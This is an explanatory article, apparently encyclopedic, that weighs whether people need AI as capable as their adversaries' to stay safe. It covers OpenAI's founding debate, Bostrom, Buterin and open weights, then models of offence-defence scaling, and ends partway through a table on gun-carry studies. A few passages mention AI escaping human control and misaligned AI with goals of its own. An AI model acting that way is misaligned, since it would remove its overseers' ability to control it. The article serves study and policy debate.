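# Do ordinary people need comparably capable AI to be safe from powerful actors?

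## The claim that people need AI as strong as their adversaries'

According to the parity argument, to be safe from governments, companies and criminals that use artificial intelligence (AI), ordinary people need AI that is about as capable. The rival view is that safety comes from limiting who can get dangerous AI, much as states limit who can get explosives. The dispute goes back at least to 2015, when the founders of OpenAI gave wide distribution of AI as a reason for starting the organization. It continues in debates about licensing AI developers and about open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify.

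Supporters seldom set the argument out in steps. A reasonable reconstruction is:

1. Capable AI lets its user harm people, for example by breaking into their accounts, manipulating them or out-negotiating them.
2. Some of those who would do such harm will have capable AI whatever the rules say. Governments and AI developers will have it legally, and criminals will steal it or download it.
3. A person's own AI can block or deter these harms.
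4. It can do so only if it is about as capable as the AI on the other side.
5. Most people, given such AI, will use it to protect themselves and others.
6. Therefore people are safer when everyone has comparably capable AI than when only some do.

The claim that people need AI as strong as their adversaries' combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that parity is *necessary*, meaning that a person without comparable AI is unsafe. If people can stop a kind of attack with weaker AI, or with none, parity isn't necessary against that attack. For example, a bank customer who needs a physical key to log in is safe from most password thieves, however clever the thieves' software. The second is that parity is *sufficient*, meaning that a person with comparable AI is safe. Cases of people coming to harm even though their AI was as good as the attacker's would be evidence against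 this.

The conclusion in step 6, that parity is *safer than limitation*, is weaker than either because it only compares two imperfect worlds. It could be true even if parity left people badly exposed, since restrictions might stop everybody except criminals.

Step 4 matters more than its usual treatment suggests, because it is the only step that supports giving people AI as strong as anyone's. Without it, the argument still supports giving people useful AI. But if a cheap, modest system protects them just as well, that conclusion is compatible with restricting the strongest systems.

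### What "comparable" means, and safe from whom

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | A person's AI is about as capable as the AI of those who might harm them | A tenant and a property company negotiate through equally good systems |
| Model parity | Access to an equally capable model, whatever the amount of computing behind it | Both use the same model, though the company runs ten thousand copies |
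| Compute parity | The ability to run as much AI as the other side: as many copies, for as long | Both can keep a thousand copies working all night |
| Limitation | Restricting who can develop, obtain or use a capability, permanently or for a time | A developer offers a model that is good at hacking only to security teams for six months |
| Powerful actor | A government, large company, AI developer or organised group with far more resources than an individual | A national intelligence agency |
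| Offence-defence balance | How much a defender must spend to stop an attack, compared with what the attack costs | If a $100 attack takes $10,000 to stop, the balance favours offence |
| Shared defence | Protection built once and enjoyed by many | A software patch that reaches every phone of one make |
| Frontier model | One of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time | GPT-4 in mid-2023 |
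| Open-weight model | A model whose files anyone can download, run and modify | A hobbyist retrains a downloaded model at home |
| AI agent | An AI system that takes actions for someone, and does not only answer questions | A program that disputes a bill with an insurer |

Model parity is the easiest kind to supply, since copying a file costs almost nothing, but compute parity is much harder. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016) that once everybody has the same algorithms or source code, the main remaining differences are in computing power and data. Influence would then follow existing wealth and power more closely. A person and a ministry may have the same model, but the ministry can run a million copies of it in a dispute between them.

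Equal protection also requires equal skill in using AI. Two people with identical systems get different protection if one asks the system to check a contract before signing it and the other doesn't think to.

The argument also depends on who the adversary is. A person facing a powerful actor starts at a disadvantage that AI might reduce. When the adversary is another individual with the same tools, neither side starts ahead, and safety depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Spreading AI widely may help people against powerful actors while also making it easier for other individuals to harm them.

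### "Many, many AIs": 2015 and the first replies

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit research company. Its founding statement, reprinted in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), called for AI to be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The word "safely" limits how widely AI should be distributed, but it is missing from the quotation in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), the reply Scott Alexander published on his blog Slate Star Codex six days later.

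Alexander's essay also quotes at length from an interview in which the journalist Steven Levy asked OpenAI's co-chairs, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whether their work would empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that humanity keeps its Dr. Evils in check because most humans are good. In the same way, he thought, "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". He contrasted this with a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else. If such an AI failed, or Dr. Evil got hold of it, he said, nothing could counteract it.

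Taken as a whole, this is the comparative claim. It is closer to policing than to self-defence, because the protection comes from a well-meaning majority acting together rather than from one person with one AI holding off Dr. Evil. In a remark that Bostrom quotes, Musk said the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", so that no small set of individuals could have "AI superpower". Musk was worried about a monopolist, whereas Levy had asked about a malicious user, and giving everyone AI does not obviously help with both.

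Alexander granted that OpenAI's plan made sense if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control, but he doubted both conditions. In a "hard takeoff", where AI goes from far below human ability to far above it within weeks or months, there is hardly any time when everyone could have comparable systems. And if AI is hard to control, openness lets the least careful person in the world determine how soon it is switched on. He imagined a Dr. Good, who tests for years before switching anything on, and a Dr. Amoral, who downloads Dr. Good's published work and switches it on at once.

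He was also not very worried about the danger on the other side, partly because governments break up companies that grow too strong. That check offers little protection when the powerful actor is the government itself.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, came to accept much of this reasoning. In a message quoted by Willison (2024), he wrote that open-sourcing everything could help unscrupulous people build an unsafe AI if they had enough hardware. He said the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Everyone could benefit from AI in this sense even if control over it were very unequal.

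Bostrom's reply was longer and more even in its judgements. He thought greater openness would probably do good in the short run, and agreed that it would make capture of the future by a small group less likely, at least where computing power is the bottleneck. His objections to relying on a multiplicity of AIs were these:

- Many AIs need not be on humanity's side. The existence of many competing modern humans did little for the other hominid species that once shared the planet with them.
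- AIs built from the same code may share the same flaw, and openness makes shared code more likely.
- A balance of power among AIs might not last without a state strong enough to enforce the law. Humans could end up like the small principalities of 17th-century Europe, looking for a strong ally and hoping it wins.
- Some technologies may favour offence however many people hold them. If engineering a destructive microorganism is cheap and stopping its spread is prohibitively expensive, then more independent actors means more chances that one of them releases it.
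- Close competition removes the option of pausing. If making an AI safe takes six months after it works, the developer who spends the six months loses the lead to one who doesn't.

The fourth objection goes straight at sufficiency. Equal access to the relevant biotechnology would leave every person in that world equally exposed.

A simple model in Bostrom's paper shows how openness reduces a large group's advantage in finding the ideas needed to build an AI. The model assumes that *k* key ideas are needed and that a lone researcher has probability *p* of finding each one in the time available. A group of *n* researchers has a higher probability, *q*, of finding each idea. If the lone researcher and the group must each find every idea themselves, the group is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to succeed. If *p* is 10% and *n* is ten, *q* is about 65%, so the group is 6.5 times as likely to succeed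 when one idea is missing and about 275 times as likely when three are missing. Publishing ideas leaves fewer to find, which reduces the group's advantage. Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic, and it leaves out hardware, but it explains why secrecy favours large organisations so heavily when many discoveries remain to be made.

Bostrom (2017) recommended in his slides "openness for now", while keeping the ability to stop sharing science and algorithms later until it is safe to resume. Krakovna (2016) observed in *Clopen AI* that people who worried about AI safety were divided over openness.

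### Jeremy Howard: the gap that limitation creates

By 2023 governments were considering licences for AI developers, and supporters of wide access used their arguments to oppose those proposals. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, made the fullest version of this case in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was responding to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by a group that included several people with ties to OpenAI and Google.

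He starts from the premise that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model won't be misused, just as nobody can guarantee this for a computer or a pen. Regulators who insist on safe models will therefore end up allowing the public only a narrow service, such as a chat window, while people inside the developer keep the full model. Full access is far more useful because it lets them retrain the model, study its internals and build the next one faster. Others will then want full access too. Large firms and most governments could afford the roughly $100 million that training cost at the time, and thieves could copy the files. The public would have to deal with all of these groups using only the narrow service.

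So Howard's standard for "comparable" AI includes the ability to alter the model, since two people may use the same model and still be unequal if only one of them can alter it.

His positive case is for shared defence. He asks readers how much safer they would feel if the world's leading specialists in cyber-security, bioweapons and social engineering could all work with the full power of AI, and anyone could use the results. This requires many independent experts to have strong models, which is a good reason to distrust a regime in which only a handful of employees have them. But it doesn't require each member of the public to match each possible attacker, and giving outside researchers full access would address part of his concern.

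Later writers have made similar arguments. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, warned of a "digital feudalism" in which users cannot inspect, adapt or control the services they depend on. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objected that the best scientists can reach the frontier only by joining one of a few secretive labs, and argued that safety comes from correcting errors. Both raise serious points about concentrated power and who gets to find mistakes, but neither shows that a private person's safety depends on having the strongest model.

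### Vitalik Buterin: technologies that favour defence

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wants power spread out, but his position differs from the case for wide access to AI, with which he is often associated. He first set it out in "My techno-optimism", a late-2023 essay that responded to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). While Andreessen's admirers in Silicon Valley wanted to accelerate technology in general, Buterin proposed choosing which technologies to accelerate, an approach he called d/acc. The "d" can stand for "defense, decentralization, democracy and differential" (quoted in CryptoSlate).

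Buterin wants to shift the offence-defence balance by speeding up tools that help defenders more than attackers, which is what he means by "differential". Parity would leave that balance unchanged, because both sides would have the same tool. An air filter that removes viruses, for example, protects the people in the room and is no use to anyone trying to infect them. It works just as well if the attacker's AI is far better than theirs.

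Buterin's second reason for not relying on equal power is that it may not last. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he said that if every AI grows exponentially, existing ratios of power stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. In a toy model where each AI's percentage growth rate is proportional to its current level and one AI starts 10% ahead, the leader is eleven times as strong as the follower by the time the follower has grown tenfold. In Buterin's worst case, whoever first made some critical discovery would suddenly leap ahead and "take over everything".

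In the same interview he put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at about 8 or 9%. He said he took seriously both the fear that AI would escape human control and the fear that a single powerful organisation would be created to prevent that and nobody could ever escape it. Giving people AI as strong as their adversaries' addresses only the second fear, and only if that parity lasts.

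Buterin went further in his follow-up essay of January 2025, writing that "We can't just accelerate the good" (quoted by Bitcoinist). He proposed legal liability for those who use, deploy and develop AI. He also proposed a limit on hardware, a worldwide "soft pause" that could cut available industrial computing power by 90 to 99%, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc: one year later"* (2025). His disagreement with the accelerationists continues. In a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), he and Guillaume Verdon, founder of the company Extropic, debate whether anyone can or should steer AI progress.

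### Open models and OpenAI's change of emphasis

In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, made the case for open models in a public letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that if everyone had models of a similar generation, governments and other large institutions could use their greater computing power to check malicious users. This is a reasonable explanation of how a large platform defeats small-time fraudsters, but the same advantage works against someone who fears the large institution. Zuckerberg also argued that openness would keep power from concentrating in a few companies, but companies like his own hold much of the computing power that his safety argument relies on.

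Open-weight models don't quite give people parity with the strongest AI either. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) estimates that the best open-weight model has been about six months behind the closed frontier for several years. Alexander was by then neutral on open weights, and said that his old objection had rested on a mistaken assumption. He had expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, so that anyone with a copy could run a frontier laboratory. In fact progress depended on computing power and training, and most people who have an open model can use it but not improve on it.

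That makes open release less frightening than Alexander had thought in 2015, but also less of an equaliser than Howard hoped, since Howard had expected people to pool their home computers to train powerful models. Alexander still doubted that open weights would last, and expected governments to ban them after the first serious AI-assisted attacks. But he thought the defenders deserved a chance to prove him wrong, because the alternative might be a future of "corporate serfs".

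OpenAI still favours distributing AI widely, but it now relies much less on a large number of good users for protection. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) says that the company wants to put "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible", and prefers decentralised power to control by a few companies. The document also warns that very capable models may make it easier to create new pathogens, and calls for a society-wide defence with countermeasures that work against any pathogen. For cyber-security, it calls for using AI quickly to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure. These shared defences would also protect people who have no AI. Altman writes that he can imagine periods when OpenAI will have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience".

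## What happens to attack and defence when both sides improve

Suppose that everyone did get AI as strong as their adversaries'. How safe they would be depends on how the strengths of attacker and defender combine to settle an attack. Economists describe this with a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's effort into a chance of winning. In the simplest one, an attacker of strength *A* beats a defender of strength *D* with probability

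*A* / (*A* + *D*)

When attacker and defender are equally strong, the attacker wins 50% of the time. If only the attacker doubles in strength, this rises to 67%, which is the harm that parity should prevent. If both sides instead become ten times as strong, it stays at 50%. Parity therefore preserves a balance, good or bad. It does not by itself create safety, since someone as strong as the burglars they face would still lose half of all encounters with them.

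The balance improves only if defence becomes more effective for the same effort. The economist Jack Hirshleifer notes in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989) that each side's effort can carry a multiplier for its effectiveness. Suppose one unit of defence offsets *b* units of attack, so that the attacker's chance of winning is *A* / (*A* + *bD*). At parity, the attacker wins 50% of the time if *b* is 1, and 1% of the time if *b* is 99. With *b* at 99, even a defender with a tenth of the attacker's strength loses only about 9% of the time, far less often than a defender who has parity but a *b* of 1. Physical login keys and air filters raise *b*. Giving both sides the same better model raises it only if the model helps defenders more than attackers.

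### Contests in which scale matters

The claim that multiplying both sides changes nothing depends on the choice of formula. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in a survey of contest functions, describe four separate ways of deriving the ratio form, but none of them is a measurement of how hacking or fraud works. Hirshleifer set out a rival form, in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two efforts:

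1 / (1 + e^(*k*(*D* − *A*)))

Here *k* sets how much a given difference in strength counts. Equal sides still win 50% of the time each, but the same percentage gap matters more as both sides grow stronger. If the attacker's strength is 110, the defender's is 100 and *k* is 0.04, the attacker wins 60% of the time. If both strengths are ten times greater, the attacker wins 98% of the time, whereas the ratio formula gives 52% in both cases. If the difference formula is more accurate, a 10% gap that is tolerable while AI is weak becomes disastrous once it is strong. That would be bad for people who rely on open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones.

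Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to suit contests on a uniform field, with full information and weapons that stay effective. He expected the difference form to suit contests with refuges, poor information and victors who get tired or distracted. Private life looks more like the second kind of contest. The difference form is better for the weak in one way, because someone who makes no effort still has some chance of escaping, whereas in the ratio form they lose everything to any attacker who makes even a slight effort.

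Both formulas treat the two efforts as separate, but attackers aim their AI at the particular defences in front of them. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) includes this in a ratio model, where the attacker's AI both strengthens attacks and makes each unit of the defender's AI less useful. The second effect can determine which side benefits, as an example with invented numbers shows. Both sides start with a strength of 1 and invest 99 units each in AI. If this raises the attacker's strength to 10 and the defender's to 100, the attacker's chance of success falls from 50% to 9%. If the attacker's AI also cuts the value of each unit of defensive AI to a hundredth, the same investments raise the defender's strength to only 1.99, and the attacker's chance rises from 50% to 83%.

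Defenders can reduce this effect by using AI to attack their own systems first. Bono doubts that they can eliminate it, because defenders, unlike attackers, must fix every weakness they find without breaking anything else.

### Two sides looking for the same flaws

Military writers often treated the offence-defence balance as a fixed ratio. If it takes $3 million of attacking forces to beat $1 million of defending forces, the balance is 3:1, and it should take $6 million to beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, showed that the ratio can change as both sides spend more. For example, a wall along a whole border is worth far more than twice as much as a wall along half of it, because attackers can go round the shorter wall. Their historical example is the Maginot Line, which France did not extend along its border with Belgium, apparently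 in part because of the cost. Germany exploited the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done better if both countries had had twice the resources.

They apply the same reasoning to software. An attacker wants "zero days", flaws that the attacker knows about but the people who could fix them don't. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds and fixes *D*, each at random. The attacker is left with, on average, *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N* zero days.

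As an illustration, suppose there are 100 flaws and each side independently finds a share *x* of them. The attacker then knows 100*x*(1 − *x*) flaws that the defender hasn't fixed. At *x* = 0.1, the attacker finds ten flaws and the defender has fixed one of them, leaving nine. At 0.5, the attacker finds 50 and the defender has fixed 25 of them, leaving 25. At 0.9, the attacker finds 90 and the defender has fixed 81 of them, leaving nine. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. The first improvements help the attacker, because two weak searchers rarely find the same flaws. Later improvements help the defender, who by then has fixed most of what the attacker finds.

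| Share the attacker finds | Share the defender finds and fixes | Flaws left for the attacker, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 90% | 9 |
| 50% | 10% | 45 |
| 10% | 50% | 5 |
| 100% | 90% | 10 |

The attacker and defender are equally capable in each of the first three rows, yet the attacker has almost three times as many openings in the second row as in the first or third. Both camps in the dispute can therefore find support in this model. If the two sides are now at 50%, restricting both to 10% reduces the attacker's openings exactly as much as raising both to 90%. But a restriction that holds back only the defender gives the worst result in the table (row four), and one that holds back only the attacker gives the best (row five).

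The last row is evidence against the need for parity. Once the defender has fixed 90 flaws, an attacker with perfect knowledge has only ten to use, one more than an attacker at parity. At that point, the defender's safety depends mostly on how much of the system they have covered and little on the attacker's ability. But even nine flaws are more than enough for an attacker who needs only one. For the expected number of usable flaws to drop below one at parity, each side must find about 99% of the flaws.

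The model assumes that the two searches are independent. They may not be if both sides use similar AI, and Garfinkel and Dafoe found that overlap favours the defender. If each side finds 50 of 100 flaws, and the defender has found 80% of those the attacker finds, the attacker is left with 10 flaws instead of 25. This supports model parity, provided that the defender searches first and acts on the results.

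Not every contest has this hump. Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce it:

- Fully covering a point stops attacks there.
- A defender who spends enough can fully cover every point.
- At some lower level of spending, gaps remain that the attacker can use.
- The attack as a whole succeeds if it gets through somewhere, and fails if it gets through nowhere.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition, since no ship can surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors. More missiles therefore get through when attacker and defender add missiles and interceptors equally. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its missile, an average of one missile gets through when there are ten on each side, and a hundred get through when there are a thousand.

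Garfinkel and Dafoe left phishing and other attacks that rely on deception for later work. These attacks seem closer to missiles than to software flaws, because a scammer can always write another message. If a filter keeps stopping 99% of scam messages while the number sent rises from 100 to 10,000, the number that reach the person rises from one to 100.

### New flaws and slow repairs

The software model also favours the defender by assuming that no new flaws appear and that every flaw the defender finds is fixed at once. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) examine the first assumption for AI assistants, where an attack may be just a cleverly worded document that the assistant reads. They prove that a defender eventually covers every attack on a finite list if testing always has some minimum chance of finding each remaining attack,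 repairs work, and later updates don't undo them. With 100 possible attacks and a 5% chance of finding each one in any round of testing, 185 rounds are enough to be 99% sure of having covered them all. With a 10% chance, 93 rounds are enough. The calculation doesn't depend on the attacker's capability, although that capability does affect how much harm happens in the meantime.

The result is weaker if the list of possible attacks keeps growing, as it does when assistants handle longer conversations and more tools. The defender still blocks each attack eventually, but at any moment some attack may still work, and a persistent attacker can look for it. AI could also lengthen the list. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) discusses the work of the researcher Andrew Lohn, who expects AI to produce "a larger number of more complex products to defend", though it may also help people design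 products with fewer weaknesses.

Attackers also multiply while a flaw stays open, as word of it spreads. In the model in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), the expected number of successful attacks stays finite only if attacker activity grows more slowly than both the discovery and the patching of flaws. A simplified version shows why the limit is so sharp. If defenders discover a flaw at a rate *r* per day and the number of attackers using it grows at a rate *g*, then by the time of discovery the number of attackers has multiplied, on average, by *r*/(*r* − *g*). With discovery at 10% a day, growth of 5% doubles the number and growth of 9% multiplies it by ten. At 10% or above, the average is infinite, because the few flaws that go unnoticed for a long time attract so many attackers. Near that limit, a small change in either rate can take a defender from safe to overwhelmed.

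AI may speed up some steps of attack and defence more than others, and *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models the release of a new AI system as a race in which this happens. In an example with invented durations (real software data comes later), an attacker and a defender learn of a flaw on the same day. The attacker needs 20 days to write a working attack. The defender needs five days to write a patch and ten to get it installed, and so wins by five days. Now suppose both sides get the same AI, use it equally well, and write code ten times as fast. The attacker needs two days. The defender writes the patch in half a day, but installation still takes ten days, so the attacker wins by eight and a half days. The defender would have been better off if neither side had the AI. Automatic installation would help this defender much more than a better model would.

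### A hundred attackers

The calculations so far mostly involve one attacker and one defender, but anyone with a phone number or an email address has many potential attackers. If each of *n* attackers independently succeeds with probability *p*, a target survives them all with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If 100 attackers each have a 1% chance of success, the target survives with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. To survive 90% of the time, the target must cut each attacker's chance from 1% to about 0.105%.

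| Number of attackers | Chance of surviving if each succeeds 1% of the time | Success rate per attacker that allows 90% survival | Defender's strength needed for this, as a multiple of each attacker's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 10% | 9 |
| 10 | 90% | 1.05% | 94 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.105% | 949 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.0105% | 9,491 |

The last column uses the *A*/(*A* + *D*) formula. Someone at parity with each attacker loses half of all attacks, and so has about one chance in a thousand of surviving ten. A hundred copies of one model count as a hundred attackers, so an equally capable model may give very little protection without equal compute.

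These figures assume that the attacks succeed or fail independently, which makes them too pessimistic in some cases. If all hundred attackers use the same AI and get the same trick from it, they will tend to succeed or fail together, because a defender who blocks that trick blocks it for all of them. The chance of surviving all hundred may then be nearer 99% than 37%.

Having more AIs can also help the defence, as Altman hoped in 2015. If a thousand equally strong AIs pool their efforts to protect one victim, the ratio formula gives a lone attacker about a 0.1% chance of winning. But if each AI protects only its own user, every contest is one against one. Altman's argument therefore requires both a large number of AIs and some arrangement for them to act together.

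Many people who could attack don't bother. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian briefly models each side as weighing the cost of effort against what it stands to gain or lose. If that cost is lower for the defender relative to the stakes, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter an attack. If it is higher, the defender has to make as much effort as it can. Somebody with modest savings may be safe because robbing them takes too long. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* notes that there are more vulnerabilities than attackers have the capacity to exploit, so a good deal of present safety may come from attackers' limited time. AI no cleverer than a mediocre hacker would remove that protection if it did the same work at a hundredth of the price.

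### The weakest member, the sum and the best effort

How much a person's own defence matters also depends on how people's efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three rules for goods that a whole community shares. Protection may equal the lowest effort anyone makes, the sum of all efforts, or the highest effort. Varian illustrates these rules with a city under siege, whose safety may depend on the lowest point of its wall, the total work the builders put in, or the highest of several walls.

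Suppose nine people each have a defence of strength 1 and a tenth has one of strength 100. Better AI then raises the strength of the first nine defences to 10.

| Protection depends on | Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weakest member | An office network that one stolen password can open | 1 | 10 |
| The sum of efforts | A shared list of scam numbers that users report | 109 | 190 |
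| The single best effort | Finding a flaw in a browser, whose maker then fixes it for everyone | 100 | 100 |

Spreading capable AI widely helps the office network most and the browser not at all. Even on the network, an individual gains little from being the only one with excellent AI. If 100 colleagues each have a 1% chance of letting an intruder in, the network has a 36.6% chance of staying safe. If one colleague reduces their own risk to zero, that chance rises only to 37.0%. Protecting the network requires a decent minimum of security for everybody, which an employer can provide by issuing login keys.

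Hirshleifer showed that voluntary effort falls short of the ideal by the least under the weakest-link rule, by more under the sum rule, and by the most under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* reports experiments in which people also free-rode least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule. This means volunteers are least likely to provide best-shot protection, the kind for which individuals least need their own strong AI, so someone has to pay for it. Bono makes a related argument that much of companies' security spending only sends attackers to a neighbour, while companies spend too little on sharing information about attacks. He presents this as an extension of his model that he has not formally derived.

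People can sometimes escape the weakest-link rule. Hirshleifer's example was a low-lying island where each resident builds part of the sea wall, and the whole island floods if any part is too low. The economist Michael Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, objects that a worried resident can build a wall around their own plot. On a square island with two residents, this means walling three side-lengths instead of two, so protection costs that resident 50% more but no longer depends on the neighbour. Similarly, people can keep their savings in an account that no family member's phone can open, so that the money's safety doesn't depend on how secure those phones are.

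How strong a person's own defences must be depends on how well shared defences work. Suppose shared defences stop a fraction *S* of attacks, the person's own defences stop a fraction *I* of those that get through, and the person can tolerate a share *r* of all attacks succeeding. Then (1 − *S*)(1 − *I*) must be no more than *r*. If the person can tolerate 1%, they need no defences of their own when shared defences stop 99% of attacks. Their own defences must stop 90% of the remaining attacks when shared defences stop 90%, and 98% when shared defences stop only half. Individuals therefore need strong defences of their own when shared ones are poor and nobody else can improve them, perhaps because the attack exploits something private, such as the person's fears or the terms of their lease. Even then, comparable AI is only one way to provide a defence that works.

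### Whether defence needs everything that offence has

Step 4 of the parity argument, that only comparably capable AI can protect people, resembles a claim made in discussions of AI takeover. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, a short post whose author admits that it is "not well argued for", proposes that an AI protecting humanity indefinitely from misaligned AI, meaning AI with harmful goals of its own, needs broadly all the capabilities of the AI it defends against. Hackers and security staff need the same understanding of computers, and both have to search for weaknesses. Lopsided conflicts also contain evenly matched fights, such as when an army patrol runs into guerrillas and both sides need to shoot straight.

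This thesis is about kinds of capability, and the post allows that the defender may need more or less of each than the attacker has, so it would not establish parity even if it were right. The post also contains a good counterexample. A defender has to rule out every weakness because an attacker needs only one, but general measures can do this without the defender knowing each weakness. For example, programmers can prove mathematically that a piece of software is free of a whole class of error. If the proof covers the right property, and the hardware and other software behave as it assumes, no attacker can find an error of that class, however intelligent they are.

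Writing such a proof may take very capable AI, and deciding what to prove takes somebody who understands attacks. The thesis is believable for the people who do this work. It is much less believable for people who use the finished software, because they need neither the AI nor the expertise. The post's conclusion that weak AI cannot defend against strong AI is therefore too sweeping.

People can also be unsafe even when their AI is as capable as an attacker's. Otto and SammyDMartin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, point out that defensive AI has to obey the law. A criminal's AI can break into other people's computers and spend stolen money, while a private security company's AI may have few options outside its clients' own systems. Defenders do have some advantages, such as public trust and the cooperation of the authorities. Otto and SammyDMartin also warn that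 an attacker who wins in one domain may not need to win in any other. If losing in any one of five independent domains is ruinous, a person with a 95% chance of holding out in each has a 77% chance of avoiding ruin.

### More than one balance

A more basic criticism, made in 2026, is that most discussion wrongly assumes a single offence-defence balance. On this view there are many balances, each specific to an attacker, a defender and an objective, and improving one can leave another unchanged or make it worse. If this is right, people who hope to make the world safe by speeding up defensive technology, as Buterin does, expect too much of it.

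The premise that AI has no single offence-defence balance is right, and not new. Garfinkel and Dafoe preferred to speak of "an" offence-defence balance, and Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, observe that the same AI system can favour offence in one use and defence in another. The criticism has most force in conflicts between states, where either side may strike first and better defences can look like preparation for an attack (the security dilemma). Ordinary people seldom have to consider striking first against scammers. Their problem is usually displacement, as when a bank improves its login system and thieves start telephoning its customers instead. That is a reason to repeat the calculation for each kind of attack, and to be wary of any single answer for AI as a whole.

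A partial shift in advantage from offence to defence may not help either. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. They do worse when offence has a large advantage, and worst in between, where deterrence requires heavy spending and wars are large when they happen. This result may not carry over to people and scammers. In the flaw-finding model, any improvement by the defender alone leaves the attacker with fewer flaws, and the middle is worst only when both sides improve together.

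## Arms in private hands and nuclear deterrence

Deterrence is the oldest form of the parity argument: if potential victims have the same weapons as their attackers, the attackers will leave them alone. People make this argument about other individuals, such as robbers, and about the government. The evidence on individuals comes mostly from American gun laws, and the evidence on the government from a century of revolts.

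### Old ladies and muggers

People can deter an attacker even if they would probably lose a fight. The economist David Friedman imagined that one little old lady in ten carries a gun, and that one in ten of those would kill a mugger who attacked her. Muggers would nearly always win, but one mugging in a hundred would end with the mugger's death. An attack is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds the chance of retaliation multiplied by the loss it would cause. If a mugger values his life at $1 million and expects to find $50, the expected loss is $10,000, or 200 times the gain. So if Friedman is right, people can be safe from attackers much more powerful than they are.

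Donohue, Aneja and Weber (2017) quote Friedman and disagree with him in *Right-to-Carry Laws and Violent Crime*. They argue that a mugger who fears an old lady may be armed might give up mugging, but he might also hit her over the head first, or bring a gun and shoot when she reaches into her bag. There is some evidence that criminals do respond this way. In a study they cite, two-thirds of prisoners held for gun offences said that the chance of meeting an armed victim had been very or somewhat important in their decision to use a gun. Donohue and colleagues also found that after states made it easier to carry guns, the share of robberies committed with a firearm rose by 18% on one estimation method and by 35% over ten years on another.

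Wider carrying could also raise crime in other ways. An argument over a parking space can become a killing if someone is armed. Thieves steal guns from cars, and Donohue and colleagues think it plausible that criminals get more than 100,000 guns a year from people who carry under these laws. Police spend time on permits and stolen weapons, and become more wary of the people they stop.

On the other side, Lott and Mustard point out in *Crime, Deterrence, and Right-to-Carry Concealed Handguns* (1996) that hidden guns can protect people who don't carry one, because a robber can't tell who does. They cite a survey in which 56% of imprisoned felons said criminals would not attack someone they knew to be armed. They also note that residents are at home in only 13% of American burglaries, compared with almost half in Canada and Britain. The burglary figures suggest that guns deter burglars, but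 these countries differ in many ways besides their gun laws.

### What happened when states let more people carry

Changes to American states' gun laws come close to an experiment on this question. At the start of the 1980s, only five states gave people a right to carry a concealed handgun. Most of the others have since passed "shall-issue" laws, which require officials to give a permit to anyone who meets set requirements, and many states now require no permit. Robbers who wanted guns mostly had them already, so these laws brought law-abiding people closer to being as well armed as robbers.

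In the 1997 version of their study, Lott and Mustard compared crime in American counties before and after such laws, using data from 1977 to 1992. They allowed for nationwide trends and for differences between counties in arrest rates, income and population. They estimated that the laws cut violent crime by about 5% and murder by about 8%, and that the remaining states could have avoided about 1,500 murders a year by adopting them. Property crime rose, which they took as a sign that criminals were switching to crimes that avoided contact with victims.

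A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, reran the analysis for its 2005 review of firearms research. Its chapter *Right-to-Carry Laws* shows how easily the results change:

| Estimate | Years of data | Violent crime | Murder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lott's original figures | 1977–1992 | −4.9% | −7.7% |
| Committee, corrected data | 1977–1992 | −1.8% (not significant) | −9.0% |
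| Committee, more years | 1977–2000 | +4.1% | −8.3% |
| Committee, more years, no control variables for income, arrests and so on | 1977–2000 | +12.9% | −2.0% (not significant) |

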